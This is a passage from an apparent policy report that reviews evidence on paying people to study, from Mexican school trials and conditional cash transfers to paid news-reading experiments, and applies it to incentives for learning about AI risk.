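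The learning may have been narrow, however. A few months before the last paid test, twelfth graders took an unpaid national maths test. Students at schools that paid only students scored 0.19 SD lower on it than students at schools that paid no one. Students at schools where staff could also earn money scored 0.18 SD higher, but that difference could be due to chance. The national test may have covered different material, which students neglected because it didn't pay, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Or students may have been saving their effort for the paid test. Behrman and colleagues can't tell which. Either way, the paid scores alone would have misled a sponsor.

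*Cheating and Incentives* (Martinelli, Parker and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the same tests. It estimated how many matching answers were coincidence by comparing pairs of students in different classrooms, who could hardly have copied from each other. According to the American Economic Association's *Learning to cheat* (2018), the reanalysis found even more cheating, with the share of students cheating in the student-only schools rising from 11% in the first year to about 30% in the third. Students may not have believed in the payments until they saw them, so a one-year pilot of a paid AI quiz could underestimate how common cheating would become.

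The Association also reports that students gained 65 to 72% of the payments through cheating. That probably exaggerates how much money the cheating added, since many copiers would presumably have earned something without cheating. Behrman and colleagues calculate that in the second year, students in the unpaid schools, who seldom copied, would have earned 56% as much under the same rules.

Cheating also varied a great deal between classrooms. In one school, the share of students who cheated was zero in one class and more than 75% in another. Payment doesn't always make cheating more common. *Do Pay-for-Grades Programs Encourage Student Academic Cheating?* (2019) reports a trial in 82 Chinese primary school classrooms that found a worrying amount of cheating but no link with the payments. However, the pupils were younger than the Mexican students, and a trial of that size could miss a modest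 effect.

### What AI has changed

A Mexican student who wanted to copy needed a classmate who knew the answers, but someone taking an online course can now use AI instead. In August 2026, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that AI could complete almost all of the university's written undergraduate assignments (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). A short quiz on AI risk is surely easier than those assignments.

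AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can also do the coursework. IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, describes American students who hand whole online courses to agents and spend the time on their phones or playing games. The report doesn't establish how common this is, but because agents can do the work, a record of finished lessons and correct practice answers is no longer good evidence that a person did it. Hirshleifer's method of paying people to master short lessons was among the most promising in the school trials, but it worked with pupils in a classroom, and people could cheat much more easily at home.

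Paid surveys have the same weakness. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested whether three AI agents could fill in a survey in February 2026. On the simplest version, Perplexity's agent finished all ten attempts, Claude's finished five and Gemini's none. Agents sometimes refused on ethical grounds, and they entered answers in distinctive ways that could help a sponsor detect them. But those tests are ten months old, and the failures and distinctive patterns are unlikely to last. Monitoring how answers are entered also doesn't catch a person who asks a chatbot and types in the reply.

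Wesolowsky's method would also work poorly, because it depends on shared mistakes and a good AI system makes few on an introductory quiz. Any detector will wrongly flag some honest people. If a million people took a quiz and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, 10,000 would lose money they had earned.

A course on AI risk should teach people when to doubt what a chatbot tells them, and a person who passed by trusting one hasn't shown that they can. Relying on a chatbot to look up a definition may not matter much, since people will still have AI after the course ends.

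People also tend to learn less when AI does the work. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in schools, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did their work, although neither use helped consistently. The evidence is recent and still thin. In March 2026, the reviewers, Walker, Fesler and colleagues, had found only 20 such studies. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* adds, citing the OECD, that students often produce better work with AI, but the improvement tends to disappear, and sometimes reverses, when they work without it.

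Even an AI tutor provided by the course can lower grades. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and activity on the course website by 0.90 SD. The students seem to have used the tutor in place of other study, without intending to cheat. A sponsor who wants to add a chatbot to a course on AI risk should therefore test the course with and without it.

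### What the remedies cost and what they miss

The most direct remedy is to hold the test in a room, check people's identity and keep their devices out. If a supervisor costs $30 an hour and watches 20 people for two hours, that comes to $3 a person, before rent and everyone's travel. Supervision would stop agents from taking the test and make it hard for anyone to claim the prize twice, a problem raised as an objection to Krantz's proposal. It wouldn't stop all copying, as Mexico shows, though giving neighbours different versions of the test would help. Nor would it prevent cramming or narrow study, and it would keep away some people who live far from a test centre or can't get time off work. Software that watches people at home avoids the travel but is intrusive. It will also bring extra legal duties in the European Union, whose AI Act classes it as high-risk (Constantin, 2026, *MIT report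 says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*).

Fresh questions stop people from learning a leaked list of answers. Their main drawback is the expert time needed to write them, try them out and make sure each new test is as hard as the last. The Mexican organisers saved some of this work by reusing about 30% of the questions each year. The gains from payment were no larger on the reused questions, so collecting every paper had apparently prevented leaks. This wouldn't work for an online quiz, because anyone can photograph a screen. An AI system can also answer new questions, so they achieve little without supervision. They are more useful against narrow study, if they require people to apply an idea to an unfamiliar case and don't just reword a definition.

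An oral test measures civic judgment better than multiple choice because a person has to explain an argument and respond to an objection, and the examiner can ask a follow-up question when an answer sounds rehearsed. At $30 an hour, a fifteen-minute interview costs $7.50. Interviewing a million people would take 250,000 hours of examiners' time. Examiners also differ in how strictly they mark, and some will be kinder to people who share their views on AI. In a video interview, the person may be getting help off-screen.

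To save money, a sponsor could interview only one winner in 20 and cancel the prize of anyone who couldn't explain their answers. This would give a fair idea of how much cheating there was but do little to deter it, because a cheat would lose an average of only $2 from a $40 prize.

A delayed, unannounced test comes closest to measuring durable understanding, since nobody can cram for it, but getting people to take it is difficult. In the Mexican trial, only about 70% of the tenth graders who took the first test also took the third two years later, even though they were still at school. A sponsor would probably lose a larger share of adults, and those who took the test might be the most motivated.

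People who do reply might not try very hard. Just before the test starts, the sponsor could offer the paid and unpaid groups the same surprise reward for correct answers. Levitt and colleagues' results suggest paying it on the spot and making it closer to $20 than $10, which would come to at most $20,000 for a thousand people. The reward would also give people a reason to consult a chatbot, so this works only if the test is supervised. A surprise test can show whether a scheme worked, but it can't motivate anyone to study beforehand, so the sponsor still has to decide what to pay people for.

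Paying for attendance removes the reason to fake a score. Somebody has to turn up if the event is in a hall, although an agent may be able to attend online. At Deliberation Day's rate, the sponsor would pay each person $150, whether or not they followed the discussion. Attendance rewards can also backfire, as they seem to have in the trial by Visaria and colleagues. The organisers could end the day with an anonymous, unpaid quiz to learn whether people had followed the discussion. Nobody would gain by cheating on it, but some people would leave the last questions blank, as the unpaid American pupils did.

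## Conditional cash transfers and what children learned

The largest schemes that pay for attendance are conditional cash transfers, which give poor families regular payments if they meet conditions such as sending their children to school. More than 60 countries have set one up. These programs are a less direct test of paying people to learn than the school trials, because the money usually goes to a parent and is also meant to relieve poverty. But some began more than twenty years ago, so researchers have been able to find the children again as adults.

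### How Progresa worked

Mexico launched Progresa in August 1997, and by the end of 1999 it reached about 2.6 million families, or about 40% of all rural families. Officials used census data to choose the poorest rural communities and then surveyed every household there to find the poor ones, as Skoufias describes in *PROGRESA and Its Impacts on the Welfare of Rural Households in Mexico* (2005).

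Every two months, the mother in a qualifying household could collect a grant for each child in grades three to nine whose teachers confirmed attendance on at least 85% of school days. A separate food payment depended on clinic visits. In late 1999 the monthly grant ranged from 80 pesos for a third grader to 265 for a ninth-grade boy and 305 for a ninth-grade girl, and no family could receive more than 750 pesos in total. The average family's payments equalled about a fifth of its monthly spending before the programme.

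The grants rose with age because older children give up more earnings by staying in school. According to *School subsidies for the poor* (Schultz, 2004), a ninth-grade girl's grant in late 1998 was 255 pesos a month, roughly two-thirds of what a child that age could earn working full time. Girls' grants were higher than boys' from seventh grade because girls tended to leave school earlier.

Administrators could not reach every village at once, so they used the delay to run an experiment. They randomly chose 320 of 506 poor localities to join first. The other 186 served as a comparison group until they began receiving payments around the end of 1999. Interviewers visited 24,000 households across both groups several times between late 1997 and late 1999.

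### More schooling, but little change in test scores

Before Progresa, about 96% of the children who had finished one of the first five grades were enrolled in school, so payments could hardly raise enrolment at that stage. But after sixth grade, only 58% went on to secondary school. Schultz found that Progresa raised this figure by 11 percentage points, about 15 for girls and 6.5 for boys. If the effects in each grade lasted, the average poor child could expect 0.66 more years of schooling by the end of ninth grade. Before the programme, the average 18-year-old had completed about 6.2 years.

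Paying families also raised enrolment far more than shortening the journey to school would have. Skoufias reports an estimate that putting every child within four kilometres of a junior secondary school would raise secondary enrolment by less than half a percentage point.

But the programme had no measurable effect on enrolled children's attendance, the amount of homework they did or their achievement test scores. Families could collect the full grant for a child who attended but learned nothing. Many of the children who returned to school for the grant left again after a year.

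The schools may have been part of the problem. Skoufias concludes that more attention should go to the quality of teaching. Some head teachers told interviewers that the new pupils from remote areas had been badly taught before and needed extra help, and a few schools that relied on televised lessons had no television set.

When researchers retested children from the original villages in 2003, they found no difference in test scores between the two groups. But the comparison villages had joined the program only about a year and a half after the others, so children in the earlier villages had only about 0.2 more years of schooling. If a year of school raises scores by 0.3 SD (an invented figure), 0.2 years would raise them by 0.06 SD, which is easy to miss.

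A programme can also lower average scores by keeping weaker pupils in school. Suppose 100 pupils would stay with or without a grant, and they average 60 on a test. A grant persuades another ten to stay, and they average 40 instead of the 30 they would have averaged if they had left. The ten have learned something and the others have lost nothing, but the school's average falls from 60 to about 58.

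Behrman, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Prospering through Prospera* (Prospera was the programme's final name), tried to correct for this with later national test data. Their model follows children from fourth to ninth grade. It estimates how likely each child is to drop out, repeat a grade or choose a certain kind of school, and how much the child's scores grow each year. It also allows for pupils who probably copied answers. The researchers then simulated the same children's progress with and without the programme.

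The study found no clear effect on test scores in fifth and sixth grade, but by ninth grade the programme had raised maths scores by 0.21 SD and Spanish scores by 0.04 SD, with larger gains among the poorest children. A simpler model that did not account for dropout or school choice gave noticeably smaller gains. The new estimate is a good reason to doubt that Mexican children learned nothing, but it does not come from random assignment. If families in the programme differed from others in some way not captured by the model, the 0.21 could be too high or too low.

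The type of school mattered too. Almost 20% of lower-secondary pupils in Mexico attend schools that teach mainly by video, often because there is no other school nearby. Behrman and colleagues found that these schools often taught pupils as well as ordinary schools did, and sometimes better. Without them, more children would have dropped out and the programme would have achieved less.

### Ten and twenty years later

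*Assessing the long-term effects of conditional cash transfers on human capital*, by Baez and Camacho, examines Colombian children whose families had received payments for up to nine years. According to a summary in *Conditional cash transfers suck* (2011), a post on the Venezuelan blog Caracas Chronicles, participants were slightly more likely to stay in school and graduate, but the programme made no difference to their test results at the end of high school. Short exposure is a weaker explanation here because payments could last so long.

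The follow-up in Nicaragua is more encouraging. The government offered families three years of payments from about 2000, and the areas that went first were chosen at random. Researchers returned to a sample of 2,709 households in 2010 and 2011, according to J-PAL's *Long-Term Effects of a Conditional Cash Transfer Program in Nicaragua*. Boys from the areas that went first had completed about half a grade more than boys from the other areas, and scored about 0.25 SD higher in maths and language. Barham, Macours and Maluccio (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from a Conditional Cash Transfer Program*, add that young men and women who received the payments at primary school age, when they were at risk of dropping out, were more likely to be working, and that the men also earned more.

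A learning gain of a quarter of a standard deviation after ten years is one of the best long-term results for any kind of payment, and it comes from a randomised experiment. It is hard to attribute the gain to the school payments alone, because the programme also provided health care and nutrition, and Barham and colleagues attribute the men's learning partly to when they received each part.

Two studies have looked at Progresa's effects in adulthood. Araujo and Macours (2021), in *Education, Income and Mobility*, returned to the original villages after twenty years. People who had been finishing primary school when the programme began had higher incomes and 0.2 to 0.3 more years of schooling if their village had joined early, though the schooling gain for men could be due to chance. Parker and Vogl (2023), in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Improve Economic Outcomes in the Next Generation?*,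 compared age groups and regions across the country and found much larger schooling gains for people who grew up with the programme, about 1.4 years for women and 1.0 for men. The men's gain is less certain because poorer regions were catching up anyway. The two studies' estimates probably differ partly because the late villages in the first study soon joined the programme too.

These results concern schooling and income, and a completed grade stays on a person's record even if she forgets what she learned. The review *Long term Impacts of Conditional Cash Transfers in Latin America* finds consistent gains in schooling in the experimental studies and some gains in learning, but many of its other estimates could be zero. Even the research on short-term effects concentrates on whether children are in school. *Educational Impacts and Cost-Effectiveness of Conditional Cash Transfer Programs in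 Developing Countries* (Garcia and Saavedra, 2017) combines 94 studies of 47 programmes and lists enrolment, attendance, dropout and completion as its outcomes.

#### What happened when Mexico stopped paying

In February 2019 the Mexican government announced that it would replace the programme, and payments stopped, often without notice. The new grants no longer depended on attendance and gave much less to poor areas. Marquez-Padilla, Parker and Vogl (2025), in *Rolling Back Progresa*, compared places where many families had received the old payments with places where few had. They estimate that enrolment among boys aged 15 to 17 fell by 12 percentage points and their employment rose by 8 points in places where every household had been covered, relative to places with no coverage.

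The researchers had thought the fall might be small, because two decades of payments could have taught families to value education or made it normal for girls to stay in school. For boys, at least, any such change was too weak to make up for the loss of the payments. A boy who left school could earn as much in construction as in any other job open to him, and high school graduates did not earn clearly more until their early forties.

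This shows that the people who had already gained schooling could keep it while the next group stopped coming. It isn't evidence of crowding out, because nobody knows how many of these boys would have been in school if the programme had never existed.

### The condition and the extra income

A conditional payment makes a family richer, and it also makes school cheaper relative to work. Schultz describes the second effect as a change in price:

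price of school = child's lost earnings + clothes, books and travel − grant

Suppose a girl could earn 380 pesos a month if she left school, and school has no other costs. A grant of 255 pesos, paid only if she attends, lowers the monthly cost of keeping her there from 380 pesos to 125. If her parents think a month of school is worth 200 pesos, they will send her with the grant but not without it. If the government instead gives them 255 pesos whatever they do, the cost is still 380. They may send her anyway, because a family that needed her wages for food can now manage without them, but the extra income would have changed their decision rather than the condition.

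Schultz did not try to separate the two effects in Mexico, but a trial in the Zomba district of Malawi did. It paid some participants only if they attended school and paid others unconditionally. The programme ran for two years, in 2008 and 2009, for girls and young women aged 13 to 22 who had never married (Baird, Chirwa and colleagues, *What happens once the intervention ends?*, 2015).

In *When the money runs out*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019) examine which effects of conditional and unconditional payments remained more than two years after the programme ended. Among girls who had been out of school at the start, conditional payments produced lasting improvements in education and fertility, but no detectable gains in anything else. Unconditional payments reduced HIV infection, pregnancy and early marriage during the programme, but these benefits disappeared soon after the payments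 stopped.

The unconditional payments probably let girls put off decisions that poverty would otherwise have forced on them, and the pressure returned when the payments stopped. The condition directed money towards schooling, which the girls would still have after the payments ended. The trial therefore supports attaching a condition if the aim is education, but unconditional payments if the main aim is to reduce early marriage during those two years.

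Checking compliance with the conditions was cheap in Mexico. Skoufias reports that administration took 8.9 of every 100 pesos and would have taken 6.6 without any conditions. But teachers already knew who was in class, whereas the sponsor of an online course would have to pay to find out who attended.

### Family Rewards in New York

New York City tried the idea in a rich country, where most children already attend school and few families depend on a child's wages. Its Family Rewards programme, launched in 2007 with private money, was the first comprehensive conditional cash transfer programme in a developed country, according to MDRC (2016), which evaluated it. For three years, families could earn money for their children's progress at school, preventive health care and the parents' work.

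Miller, Riccio and colleagues report in *Testing a conditional cash transfer program in the U.S* (2015) that a randomized trial found the programme substantially reduced poverty and hardship while it ran. Riccio writes in *New findings on New York City's conditional cash transfer program* (2013) that its overall effects were more modest than its designers had hoped. Seedco's *New report finds positive effects of family rewards program on teens* highlights an increase in the share of academically proficient teenagers who took part in academic activities. Seedco helped to run the programme, so it had a reason to emphasise good results. Still, the benefit to teenagers who were already doing well resembles the result in Houston, where payment for maths helped the strongest pupils most.

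### From years of school to a few hours of study

Progresa paid for far more of people's time than a scheme on AI risk could. If a school year has 800 hours of lessons, the extra 0.66 years of schooling comes to 528 hours, 66 times the length of an eight-hour Deliberation Day. A day's discussion is unlikely to raise scores on a test as broad as Mexico's. A course on AI risk could still clearly improve scores on questions about what it covered, since many adults probably know very little about the subject already.

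Extra income would also matter less. An unconditional $40 gives an adult in a rich country almost no new reason to study AI, so nearly all the effect would have to come from the condition. The exceptions are people who would have to pay for childcare or lose a shift's wages to attend. For them, part of the payment works as Progresa's did, by covering the cost of attending.

The Mexican and Malawian results support the claim that payment can get people into a classroom, including people who had dropped out. What they learn there depends on the teaching. Progresa could rely on schools that had teachers, a curriculum and years to correct a bad lesson, yet test scores improved slowly, if at all. A sponsor of a course on AI risk has to provide the lessons as well as the money. The video schools suggest that the lessons don't have to be taught in person, though their pupils were enrolled full time.

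A trial for adults would have the same problem if payment kept weaker learners in the course. Suppose 100 people take an unpaid course and only the 20 keenest finish, with an average test score of 70. Another 100 are offered money, and 80 of them finish, with an average of 60. Comparing only the finishers would suggest that payment reduced learning, even though 60 more people stayed and may have learned something. The sponsor should therefore test everyone in both groups, including those who dropped out in the first week.

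## Trials that paid adults to study, answer questions or follow the news

Far fewer trials have paid adults to learn than have paid pupils. Some researchers have paid adults to attend a class, and more have paid them for correct survey answers. Three teams have used money to get people to follow news they would otherwise have ignored, and their experiments lasted long enough to show what people did after the payments stopped.

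### Payment for coming to class

Brooks and co-authors ran a randomized trial of paying adults in the UK to attend literacy classes, the only such UK trial that they knew of. They randomly divided 29 classes into two groups and later dropped one that turned out to be ineligible. Learners in one group earned £5 (about $10 at the time) for each session they attended.

The payments seem to have reduced attendance. Learners in the paid classes attended about 1.5 fewer sessions than those in the unpaid classes (plausibly between 0.3 and 2.8 fewer). They also scored slightly lower in reading, though that could be due to chance. Such a surprising result from only 28 classes is weak support for a general rule, and Brooks and co-authors asked for an urgent repeat with a larger payment. Still, people who enrol in a voluntary literacy class presumably want to be there, and the laboratory experiments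 suggested that promising to pay people for taking part is riskiest when they are already motivated. The sum may also have been too small to make up for any loss of pride in attending.

Text message reminders worked better than payments. In a large field experiment on government-sponsored literacy and numeracy courses for adults in the UK, about a quarter of students stopped attending within ten weeks. The reminders raised attendance by 7 percentage points over the whole trial and improved exam results. The sponsor of an evening course on AI risk could send every participant reminders for very little money, and should measure their effect before adding cash.

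After people in India took a course in financial education, Carpena and co-authors offered some of them money for correct answers about what they had learned. The course improved people's basic awareness of financial choices but not their ability to solve problems that needed a lot of arithmetic. The money made no difference to their scores. Carpena and co-authors concluded that people had found the material too hard and that inattention was not the main problem.

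### Payment for correct answers

Paying people for correct answers can raise their scores even if they haven't taken a course. Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia (2008) put political questions to more than 1,200 Americans. They offered some people $1 for each correct answer, gave others a day to reply instead of a minute, and gave a third group both. People in these groups gave 11% to 24% more correct answers, so someone who would otherwise get ten right would get eleven or twelve.

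People with only a minute to answer had no time to learn anything, so their extra correct answers must have come mostly from trying harder to remember. Those with a day could also look things up. Prior and Lupia argue that ordinary surveys therefore underestimate what citizens know or could find out. Their argument applies to the survey Ackerman and Fishkin cite, in which voters correctly identified the candidates' positions 38% of the time. But if payment or extra time raised that figure by the same proportion as in the trial, it would reach only 42 to 47%, so most of the ignorance would remain.

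Payment also makes people more candid. John Bullock and co-authors (2015) studied factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree, such as how the economy did under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties' answers by more than half, and the gap shrank further when people were also paid for admitting they didn't know. Many respondents had apparently been giving the answer that flattered their own party without believing it.

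People could answer questions about AI in the same way. Someone who dislikes AI companies may say that AI has caused mass unemployment without being at all sure of it, and an enthusiast may deny that a well-documented accident happened. Paying people for answering "don't know" helps separate belief from loyalty and guesswork. Suppose a question has four answers and the correct one earns $1. A pure guess earns 25 cents on average, so someone with no idea has a reason to guess. If "don't know" earns 35 cents, that person earns more by admitting it, and only people who are more than 35% sure of an answer have a reason to pick one.

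Such payments give researchers a better measurement of what people already know. They don't show that payment would lead anyone to learn more.

### Money and misinformation

Judging whether a claim is true takes both effort and information, and payment helps with the effort. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, describes a 2024 experiment in which 3,999 people judged whether posts on a mock social network were scientifically sound. Of the approaches tested, offering more money for correct answers improved accuracy the most and was the only one that got people to use a search engine. In another experiment that year, people read evidence from two witnesses after learning that one of them was lying. Many believed both, but an extra €5 for keeping the facts straight significantly reduced their mistakes. Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Closing the Motivation Gap* that incentives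 made people better at recognising misleading images and at checking them.

Money can fail or even backfire when people have less information to work with. Max Lu and Bertrand Schneider asked 300 people to decide which headlines were true. Some received $1 for taking part, while others had a chance to win $250, and some in each group could also consult an AI system's analysis of a headline's credibility. Nagelhout (2025) reports in *Fighting Misinformation with Artificial Intelligence* that people who had the chance of $250 but no AI analysis did worse overall than those without that chance. They spotted false headlines about as well but rejected more of the true ones.

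In an invented example, a reader judges ten true and ten false headlines. She accepts seven of the true ones and rejects seven of the false ones, for a score of 14. The prize then makes her more suspicious, so she accepts only five true headlines while still rejecting seven false ones, and her score falls to 12. A sponsor who paid people to spot false claims about AI, but never tested them on true ones, would count her as a success.

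The AI analysis made no noticeable difference without the prize, but people who had both did better than the comparison group. About a quarter of those with access to the analysis never opened it, which may be why it helped only with the prize. If the researchers divided people evenly, each group had only about 75 members, so the result needs repeating. The result does fit other evidence that effort alone isn't enough. People tend to believe a claim more when they have heard it before, and paying them for accuracy did not weaken that tendency in research by Nadia Brashier and colleagues, as reported by Nieman Lab (2021). In Brashier's earlier work, asking people to rate the truth of each statement did help, but only when they already knew something about the subject.

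Many people know little about AI risk, so a prize for judging claims about it could easily make them more suspicious without making them more accurate. The sponsor has to teach the subject first or show people where to look.

### When the news is free

Offering people a free news source is not enough by itself to get them to use it. Andrew Trexler, writing for the University at Buffalo (2026), describes inviting randomly selected voters in Chatham County, North Carolina, to join a study before the 2022 midterm elections. About half of those who completed the first survey received a free two-month digital subscription to the local paper, The News & Observer. Only 3.8% of them, fewer than 20 people, activated it.

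Dolan (2024), in *Free newspaper subscriptions were offered to thousands. The results were stunningly bleak*, compares this with a larger trial in Pennsylvania by Daniel Hopkins and Tori Gorton. They offered 2,529 people 13 free weeks of a major state newspaper online, and 44 signed up. Those who declined weren't apathetic, since 92% of participants had voted in the previous midterm elections and many followed national news closely. Some Republicans said the papers were biased. Hopkins and Gorton then promoted particular articles in people's Facebook feeds. The posts appeared tens of thousands of times, but knowledge of state politics hardly changed.

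Receiving a daily newspaper may not teach people much. In *Does the Media Matter?*, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan gave randomly chosen people free subscriptions to The Washington Post or The Washington Times before Virginia's 2005 election for governor. They found no effect on the recipients' political knowledge.

The time it takes to read a publication is a much bigger burden than the subscription price, so making the subscription free removes only a small part of the burden. Time is also the main burden in learning about AI risk, since anyone with an internet connection can already read about it for free.

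### Small rewards in Beijing

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether a temporary reward could succeed where a free offer did not. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, without telling them that the study was about censorship. They set aside 331 students who already had software for reaching the foreign websites that China blocks. They then gave two-thirds of the other 1,476 students, chosen at random, 18 months' free use of such software, which normally cost $25 a month.

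Chen and Yang also chose two-thirds of the students at random and encouraged them for four months to read foreign news. In the first two months they sent these students four newsletters, which introduced blocked news sites and explained that these often reported sensitive events differently from Chinese media. In the next two months they sent four quizzes and paid $2.50 for each one answered correctly, up to $10 in total. Students could find the answers within a couple of minutes on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times. One question was what share of China's groundwater was polluted, according to an article there.

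Free access alone had almost no effect. Only 53% of the students who got the software without encouragement activated it, despite six rounds of reminders. Those who then used it regularly mostly visited sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook, and fewer than 5% of them made a habit of reading foreign news.

The newsletters also had little effect, but the quizzes increased news reading. While they were running, encouraged students spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on The New York Times. In the 14 months after the last quiz, encouraged students who had activated the software still spent 4.4 more minutes a week on the site than similar students who had received only the software. Chen and Yang (2019), the version published a year later, reports the same main findings but a lasting increase in foreign news reading of 3.4 minutes a week.

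The extra 4.4 minutes of reading a week is not much, though American subscribers to The New York Times averaged only about 13 minutes on its website. Over 14 months, it adds up to about four and a half hours, in return for at most $10. The figures come from the software's records, so they don't depend on students' memories or on a wish to please the researchers.

The hope of another paid quiz probably doesn't explain why students kept visiting. Nobody had told them which quiz would be the last, but they could always wait for a question to arrive before looking up the answer. Their reading also followed the news. It more than doubled in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about the offshore wealth of powerful people, and again when Donald Trump spoke by phone to the president of Taiwan.

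#### What the students knew 13 months later

In April 2017, 13 months after the last quiz, Chen and Yang asked all the students about seven recent events that the Chinese media had not reported freely. None of these events had appeared in the newsletters or the paid quizzes. Students with both the software and the encouragement got 0.9 more answers right than the others. Their free subscriptions had just expired, so most couldn't look up the answers. These students were also more likely to have heard of past protests, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement. To check for bluffing, Chen and Yang asked about a "Tomorrow Revolution" that they had made up, and almost nobody claimed to know of it. About 76% of the original participants completed this survey, and the share was similar in every group.

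Of the trials that paid adults, this one comes closest to measuring durable understanding, although its questions tested whether students knew about events, not whether they could reason about them. The students knew more because they had kept reading, not because they remembered the quizzes. For AI risk, a reading habit might even be more useful than a good memory, since much of what people learn this year will soon be out of date.

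The Beijing students who knew least at the start gained the most, as did those from poorer and less educated families, but in Houston the weakest pupils did worse. One possible reason for the difference is that the Beijing task was so easy. A student who went to the right page could hardly fail, so she had no reason to conclude that reading the news was too hard for her.

Students' roommates also benefited slightly. When a student read foreign news and knew about an event, her roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this effect was too small to inform the whole student population by word of mouth.

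It is less clear whether the students' judgment improved. Those who read foreign news rated their trust in China's central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and they expected lower economic growth. They could earn money for accurate forecasts of the Shanghai stock index, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate than the other students'. One forecast is weak evidence, but Chen and Yang also caution that although these students came to think more like long-standing readers of foreign media, they weren't necessarily getting closer to the truth.

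#### Was it the money?

Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated foreign news and changed their minds once they had tried it. The evidence for this is fairly good. Encouraged students came to trust foreign outlets more and said they learned more from them. The monthly price they were willing to pay for software that gets round the censors rose by about a third, while it hardly changed in the other groups. About 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew their access at the end, but this is weaker evidence of an interest in news, because nearly 21% of the students who received only the software also renewed it, and they had hardly read any foreign news. Chen and Yang accept that habit, or a one-time reluctance to open a foreign news site, could also explain part of the result.

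The experiment doesn't show how much the $2.50 contributed, because no group received the same quizzes without the money. The questions alone may have prompted some students to visit the site. The newsletters also always came before the quizzes, which might have achieved less without them. A sponsor copying the scheme for AI risk could cheaply measure the effect of the money by sending some people unpaid quizzes.

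In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yang said, "We need to tell people where to look." The newsletters did this but had little effect until the quizzes gave students a reason to follow the advice. Each quiz in Beijing directed students to a single page to find one fact. Money without such directions might have achieved less, as with Fryer's pupils in New York, who had few ideas about how to earn more.

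### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, based their method partly on the Beijing experiment, but chose people who already had a favourite news source and strong opinions about the alternative. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find American households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative channel, and hardly any CNN, which conservatives tend to distrust. They then wrote to these households and invited them to take a paid survey.

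In Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the two researchers explain that they next asked people to choose up to seven evening hours a week when they would be willing to watch CNN for money. They offered a randomly chosen group of the willing participants $15 an hour to watch for four weeks in September 2020, while the rest carried on as usual. The researchers sent five surveys at unpredictable times during those weeks, with questions about the programmes people were supposed to be watching. Viewers had to answer correctly to be paid, and on average they got 12.4 out of 15 questions right.

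The paid group had 304 people and the unpaid group 459, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, so a typical viewer earned about $350 over the month. Nobody told them to stop watching Fox, and some recorded its programmes to watch later, according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction.

Three days after the payments ended, the two groups differed on many questions. The paid viewers were 6 percentage points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled Covid-19 better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by post. Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that they were also 11 points less likely to say it was more important for the president to contain violent protesters than to deal with the coronavirus.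 They became more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. Their opinion of Trump fell slightly, but their party loyalties and votes didn't change.

These viewers were mostly committed Republicans, so it is impressive that they learned anything from a channel they disliked. But what they learned depended on what CNN chose to cover. Fox gave about fifteen times as much coverage as CNN to the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states that Trump's government had helped to arrange. The paid viewers ended up knowing more about stories that suited one side and less about those that suited the other. People paid to follow a single newsletter on AI risk would probably end up with similar gaps, whether its writers were alarmed about the risk or dismissive of it.

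Most of the viewers went back to Fox, and many of the effects seem to have disappeared by the last survey some months later, although Kalla calls the later data inconclusive. Kalla said on CNN that viewers want to "just watch the side that makes them feel good".

### Why the reading lasted and the viewing did not

A newer experiment helps explain the difference, because it combined features of the other two. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, worked with thousands of people in Türkiye, where politics is at least as divided as in the United States. They mainly assigned government supporters to an independent outlet critical of the government, and opponents to a pro-government one. For seven months, participants followed their outlet on social media, received three of its headlines a week through an app,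 and could take a monthly quiz that paid for correct answers about its stories. People in the comparison group took similar quizzes on unrelated subjects, so the differences between the groups came from the news rather than the chance to earn money.

By the end, government supporters were consuming more opposition media than the comparison group (by 0.42 standard deviations), and opponents were consuming more pro-government media (by 0.18). Bowles and colleagues found that people were still more exposed to these outlets at least a year after the rewards stopped. Only about 45% of participants answered that last survey, but the response rate was similar in every group. Among participants who shared their Twitter accounts, those assigned an outlet were still 22 to 25 percentage points more likely to be following it several months after the study.

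| Trial | Reward | News habits afterwards | Knowledge and views afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing (Chen and Yang) | Up to $10 for four quizzes over two months | Extra reading continued for 14 months | Better knowledge of new events after 13 months |
| United States (Broockman and Kalla) | $15 an hour for four weeks of CNN | Most viewers returned to Fox | Many changes in belief faded within months |
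| Türkiye (Bowles and colleagues) | Monthly quizzes for seven months | Higher exposure for at least a year | Better opinion of the ruling party lasted a year among those assigned pro-government outlets |

Hostility to an outlet clearly matters, but it can't fully explain why Fox viewers stopped watching CNN while the students, who had no quarrel with The New York Times, kept reading it. In Türkiye, too, opposition outlets gained less of an audience among the government's firmest supporters than among its milder ones. Yet that trial also showed that people can keep following news from the other side after the rewards end, even in a bitterly divided country.

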